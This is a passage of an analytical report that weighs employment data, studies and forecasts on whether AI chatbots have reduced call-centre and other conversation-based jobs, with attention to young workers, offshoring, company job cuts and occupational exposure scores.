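AI systems have succeeded most clearly in conversations with a defined outcome, a short relationship and mistakes that do little harm. The AI interviewer had to collect enough information for a yes-or-no decision, it spoke to each applicant once, and a recruiter reviewed the result. ByteDance's system handled single queries from users who could still reach a human if it failed. Therapy has none of these features, and the AI's lead there is small and depends on what researchers compare it with.

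Mistakes often do little harm only because a person is checking the AI system's work. In the Philippines, a bad interview did little harm because a recruiter made the hiring decision. In Stockholm, a psychologist would have stopped a bad message. An employer who removes the checker to save money is using a system that neither trial tested. Employers will be strongly tempted to do so where, as in Stockholm, the checker never finds anything to correct. But that trial covered only a few hundred or so messages from each source, too few to reveal a rare and serious error.

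Debt collection is an exception to this pattern. The outcome is a payment, each call is short, and the lender can seemingly just call again if one fails, yet the AI did clearly worse. The difference is that the borrower does not want what the caller wants. Applicants want the job and travellers want the new flight, so they put up with an unnatural voice and repeat themselves when the machine mishears, while a borrower can use any weakness in the caller as a reason to hang up.

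Teaching may be more like debt collection than customer support, because a tutor also has to get people to do something they would rather put off. In the Sierra Leone trial a teacher got the pupils to do the work, and in the Tennessee trial the pupils mostly didn't use the AI tutor.

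## Which human-facing jobs have changed first

AI systems can now hold some work conversations from start to finish, but that doesn't show whether employers need fewer people. Call centres are the best place to check, because the work is almost all conversation and companies introduced chatbots there early. Several organisations also count call centre staff, though their counts seem to contradict each other.

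### Three counts of call-centre jobs

In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarter-end readings going back to 2009, only the latest eight were lower than the reading a year earlier. The fall began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing.

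AI does not seem to have reduced call-centre employment in the Philippines, the largest employer of call-centre workers. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (2026), reports that employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explains this with the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had led people to burn more coal, because each unit of power cost less. Slok thinks AI likewise makes customer calls cheaper, so companies buy more of them.

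The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service, and 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). On average, those organisations had cut 16.7% of their agents over the previous 18 months.

The Gartner and Revelio figures are closer than they look. If all the surveyed organisations were the same size, and the others neither grew nor shrank, total headcount would have fallen by:

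0.21 × 16.7% ≈ 3.5%

The real effect may be larger, because 45% of the leaders reported a hiring freeze. Under a freeze, a call centre shrinks as agents leave, and a manager may not count that as a job cut or attribute it to AI.

The Philippine growth is also consistent with a global fall in jobs. Nearly doubling to 2 million jobs in nine years means adding roughly 110,000 a year. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, cites the analyst firm Cavell's estimate that the world had 15.3 million contact-centre agents in 2025. A 5.3% fall to that level would be a loss of about 860,000 jobs, several times what the Philippines added over the same period.

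The counts also cover different work. The Philippine figure comes from the trade association for IT and business process outsourcing, an industry that includes IT support and back-office processing as well as calls. The industry's total can therefore rise while phone work falls. Revelio Labs draws heavily on online professional profiles, which probably miss many agents in poorer countries, so its global figure may give rich countries too much weight.

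The Philippine series also stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio Labs recorded its steepest fall in the most recent quarter. In 2022 the Philippine industry planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end of that range is slightly below the 1.9 million people Sellers reports it employed at the end of 2025. The industry association's president blamed AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries.

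Slok's other evidence is weaker. He points out that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a national unemployment rate depends on much more than one industry.

Wages may explain why rich countries lost jobs first. Rogelberg puts monthly pay at about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino agents and roughly $2,866 for Americans, so an AI system can cost less than an American agent but more than a Filipino one. 이 (2026) reports for the Korean news site Newsway that Goldman Sachs found slower job growth in AI-exposed industries since late 2022, especially in call centres, with the clearest pattern in Germany, Australia and the United States.

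Agents who leave the industry rarely move into better-paid work. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Unlike headcounts, payroll records can show which workers lost out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP up to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by the language-model exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, using GPT-4's ratings. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, telemarketers, receptionists, bank tellers and debt collectors, as well as accountants and programmers.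 Elementary school teachers and mental health counsellors are in the middle fifth, and health aides are in the least exposed.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would have had 1.10 workers for every one in 2022, but they had 0.89:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

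Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs still rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the occupations where early-career employment fell substantially.

The gap came from hiring. Young people already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. In customer support, this would mean fewer openings for young people looking for a first job, which fits the hiring freezes in the Gartner survey.

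In the middle fifth of occupations by exposure, employment of young workers was 1.3 percentage points lower relative to the least exposed fifth, a difference well within the margin of error. In the next fifth up, which includes hotel desk clerks and estate agents, it was 14.5 points lower, and in the top fifth it was 17.9 points lower. Each fifth mixes many kinds of work, so the result for the middle fifth doesn't establish that teaching or counselling held steady, but it shows no sign of a fall.

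How people use AI in a job also seems to matter. The study used records of conversations with Claude to separate tasks that users hand over entirely from tasks they do with Claude's help. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much users handed over, while working with Claude's help made no clear difference. In the later records, customer service representatives were among the occupations where users handed over the most, and home health aides and mental health social workers were among those where they handed over the least.

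The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline using a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 2026 version uses the simpler comparison above, so its 19% is not comparable with the earlier 13%. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened. The estimates that adjust for firm shocks point in the same direction, although their precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

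### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Chatbots spread at about the same time as several other changes, including a rise in US interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes, and the fall in the top fifth went from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Their adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mostly picks up effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affect a support centre.

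Payroll records don't fit well with the idea that over-hiring during the pandemic explains the later fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Hiring fell sharply when the pandemic began, but it fell less in exposed jobs, and departures from those jobs fell more. As a result, by mid-2020 young people's employment in exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed jobs, had risen to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since dropped about 30 points. The gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment is now about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Leaving out technology firms makes the fall only slightly smaller, which suggests that a slowdown in technology hiring after the pandemic wasn't the main cause.

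The payroll study found the same pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so outsourcing can't be the whole explanation. But offshoring is much harder to rule out for customer service, because telephone agents' work can easily move abroad. ADP's records cover workers in the United States, so a job that moved to Manila and a job that a chatbot took over look the same in them. Philippine employment grew throughout this period, which suggests that some jobs did move.

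Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the 17.9-point fall to 9.1 points, a larger change than any other adjustment makes. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The difference could also be part of AI's effect on jobs, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn on courses. The data can't separate these two explanations.

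The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP payroll records, but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, where the gap could be due to chance. The two sources give very similar results for professional services, information and finance. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than unexposed ones. Those sectors employ many of the people who teach and care for others, so the payroll figures are a poor guide to that work.

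Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, make the strongest case for caution. They used public data on industries and measured how much worse exposed industries did than others for workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. In changes of the logarithm of employment, which are close to percentage changes when small, the result was:

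(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.070) = −0.178

Young people's log employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere, while older workers' rose by 0.023 in exposed industries and by about 0.070 elsewhere. The difference between the two age groups' gaps is about −0.18, a relative fall of about 16% for young people in exposed industries, which is close to the payroll result. But the same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −0.193 for the 2008–09 recession, before large language models existed. Young people's employment in office industries seems to fall in relative terms whenever firms stop hiring.

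After the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, but recently older workers' employment there seems to have held up. Meng and Chen conclude that young people have less access to exposed jobs, but that the data can't establish that AI is the cause. A separate comparison by occupation gave −0.127, but only −0.020 when every combination of occupation, state and month counted equally.

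Research in other countries is just as divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that find falling employment or hiring of young workers in exposed US and Swedish jobs, and others that find no distinct decline in junior hiring since language models appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. The case that AI has reduced employment is probably stronger in customer support than in most exposed jobs, because companies openly use it there to answer customers, but nobody has separated its effect from that of offshoring.

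### Firms that cut support staff

Companies can say why they cut jobs, which employment data can't show, but they have reasons to name a flattering cause. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles, adding, "I need less heads." Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the announcement also promoted its own product.

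In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles because a new voice bot was taking calls. The finance workers' union challenged the cuts, and in August the bank reversed the decision, said it had been wrong to treat the roles as redundant, and apologised to the staff.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its automation of customer service. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents.

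Call-centre outsourcing companies have reported more targets than results. Revelio Labs notes that TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of TaskUs has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%.

In the Gartner survey, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired people after earlier job cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner's analysts blame firms for cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do, rather than what it had done. But the 7% amounts to about 19 organisations, and some may have made the original cuts for reasons other than AI.

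### Eight occupations compared

If the scores from earlier sections predict job loss well, shrinking occupations should score higher than growing ones. The table compares three of these scores with official US employment figures. A blank cell means that none of the sources cited here gives the figure.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | SML score (2018) | Language-model exposure, by fifth (5 = highest) | Official employment change |
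|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | | 5 | about −25% (2023–25) |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | | 5 | −9.9% (2022–25) |
| Travel agents | 0.099 | | 5 | |
| Interpreters and translators | | | among the highest (Copilot records) | |
| Concierges | 0.21 | 3.90 | | |
| Mental health counsellors | 0.0048 | | 3 | |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.0044 | | 3 | |
| Home health and personal care aides | 0.74 (personal care aides only) | | 1 | |

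The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2,879,840 customer service representatives in what appears to be its May 2022 survey. The 2025 figure of 2,595,750 comes from Lewis's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, an article for a company that sells voice AI. It appears to be the agency's own estimate for May 2025.

A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey counted 81,580 telemarketers in May 2023. *Fastest declining occupations*, a table from the Bureau's job projections, gives 60,900 for 2025, which is 25% lower. The real fall may be greater, because the projections cover more kinds of worker than the survey does. In the projection data alone, the number of telemarketers fell 9.6% in a year, from 67,400 in 2024, as listed in O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, to 60,900 in 2025.

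The survey is also slow to show changes in employment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), each estimate combines three years of responses, so the figures for May 2025 partly reflect how firms staffed themselves in late 2022. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it misses the many interpreters and translators who freelance.

Language-model exposure fits the table best, but only by a small margin. The two shrinking occupations have the highest exposure scores and care aides have the lowest. Home health and personal care aides are now the largest US occupation, with 4.3 million jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that healthcare support jobs will grow by 13.3% by 2035. The exposure score doesn't distinguish telemarketers from customer service representatives. Frey and Osborne correctly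 rated telemarketers as more at risk, but they also rated personal care aides as more at risk than customer service representatives. The SML column can't be judged, because the 2018 paper gave scores for only eleven occupations, and concierges are the only one of them in the table.

Eight occupations could show very little even if the table had no empty cells. A score's ranking of them would need a correlation of about 0.74 with the ranking of job changes to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With two known changes, a random ranking would get the order right half the time.

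The payroll study is a much bigger test, covering more than 600 occupations, but it doesn't show which measure is best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including SML scores and the Copilot records. With each measure, employment of the youngest workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed fifths. The measures differ a great deal in how they rate individual jobs, but much less on which broad group of jobs has done worst.

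High exposure doesn't always mean fewer jobs either. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that combined employment in 18 occupations the agency had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives led the losses. Without medical secretaries, the fall was 1.6%. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs in total, so medical secretaries must have gained over 100,000. Medical secretaries book appointments and answer patients' questions, much as call-centre agents do, but they work in a fast-growing industry.

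### The order so far

Freelancers who work with text were probably affected first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Clients can stop ordering translations without laying anyone off. Live interpreting may well have changed later, since automating it requires fast, reliable speech technology, but official statistics count interpreters and translators together, so they can't confirm this.

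Telemarketers and customer service representatives in high-income countries came next. Global call-centre headcount peaked in December 2023 and has been lower than a year earlier in every quarter since the second half of 2024. Telemarketing has shrunk faster, although call blocking and online advertising may explain part of that. In both jobs, relationships are short and much of the conversation is repetitive, as in the trials where AI systems did best.

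Offshore call centres seem to be changing more slowly. The Philippine industry was still growing in 2025, but it has scaled back its plans. Within each country, young people looking for a first job appear to be affected before existing staff, because firms can shrink a call centre by not replacing people who leave.

Teaching and counselling jobs show no clear decline, and care work is growing. This is weaker evidence than it seems that machines can't do the talking in these jobs, because an ageing population needs more carers whatever chatbots can do, and a public school can't cut teachers as quickly as a company can close a phone line. The order in which jobs have changed so far may therefore reflect how easily employers can stop hiring as much as how well machines can talk.

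### Forecasts of job loss

Forecasts differ on whether the number of call-centre jobs will rise or fall. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), the research firm Forrester expects that half of call-centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030. Cavell expects the number of human agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, though it estimates that there would be about 1.9 million more without automation. In its table *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US customer service representatives will fall by 5.3% between 2025 and 2035.

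| | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | | |
| Global call-centre headcount (Revelio Labs) | December 2023 to mid-2026 | −2.2% |
| US customer service representatives | 2022–25 | −3.4% |
| **Forecast** | | |
| Call-centre workers (Forrester) | 2026–30 | −16% |
| Human agents worldwide (Cavell) | 2025–29 | +2.4% |
| US customer service representatives (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2025–35 | −0.5% |

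For Forrester to be right, jobs would have to disappear about seven times as fast as they have since the peak. That is possible, because AI voice agents have improved quickly and firms can cut jobs faster once they trust a system. But Gartner expects resolving a customer's problem with generative AI to cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. If so, many firms would have little reason to replace those agents.

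The Bureau of Labor Statistics projection for customer service representatives looks too mild. The agency assumes that technology will improve at its historical pace, and it calls its figures a scenario, not a forecast. Lewis reports that its previous projection had 2,673,300 representatives in 2034. The agency's figure for 2025 is 2,666,000, so the occupation has already shrunk by more than the agency expected in ten years. Lewis's figure of 218,000 jobs lost in a single year is too high because it comes from subtracting a survey figure from a projection figure. The projection tables show a fall of about 148,000, or 5%.

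Executives' predictions have also shifted. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named customer support among the jobs that would be "totally, totally gone". Sellers reports that by May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace workers. Neither statement included a date or number that anyone could check.
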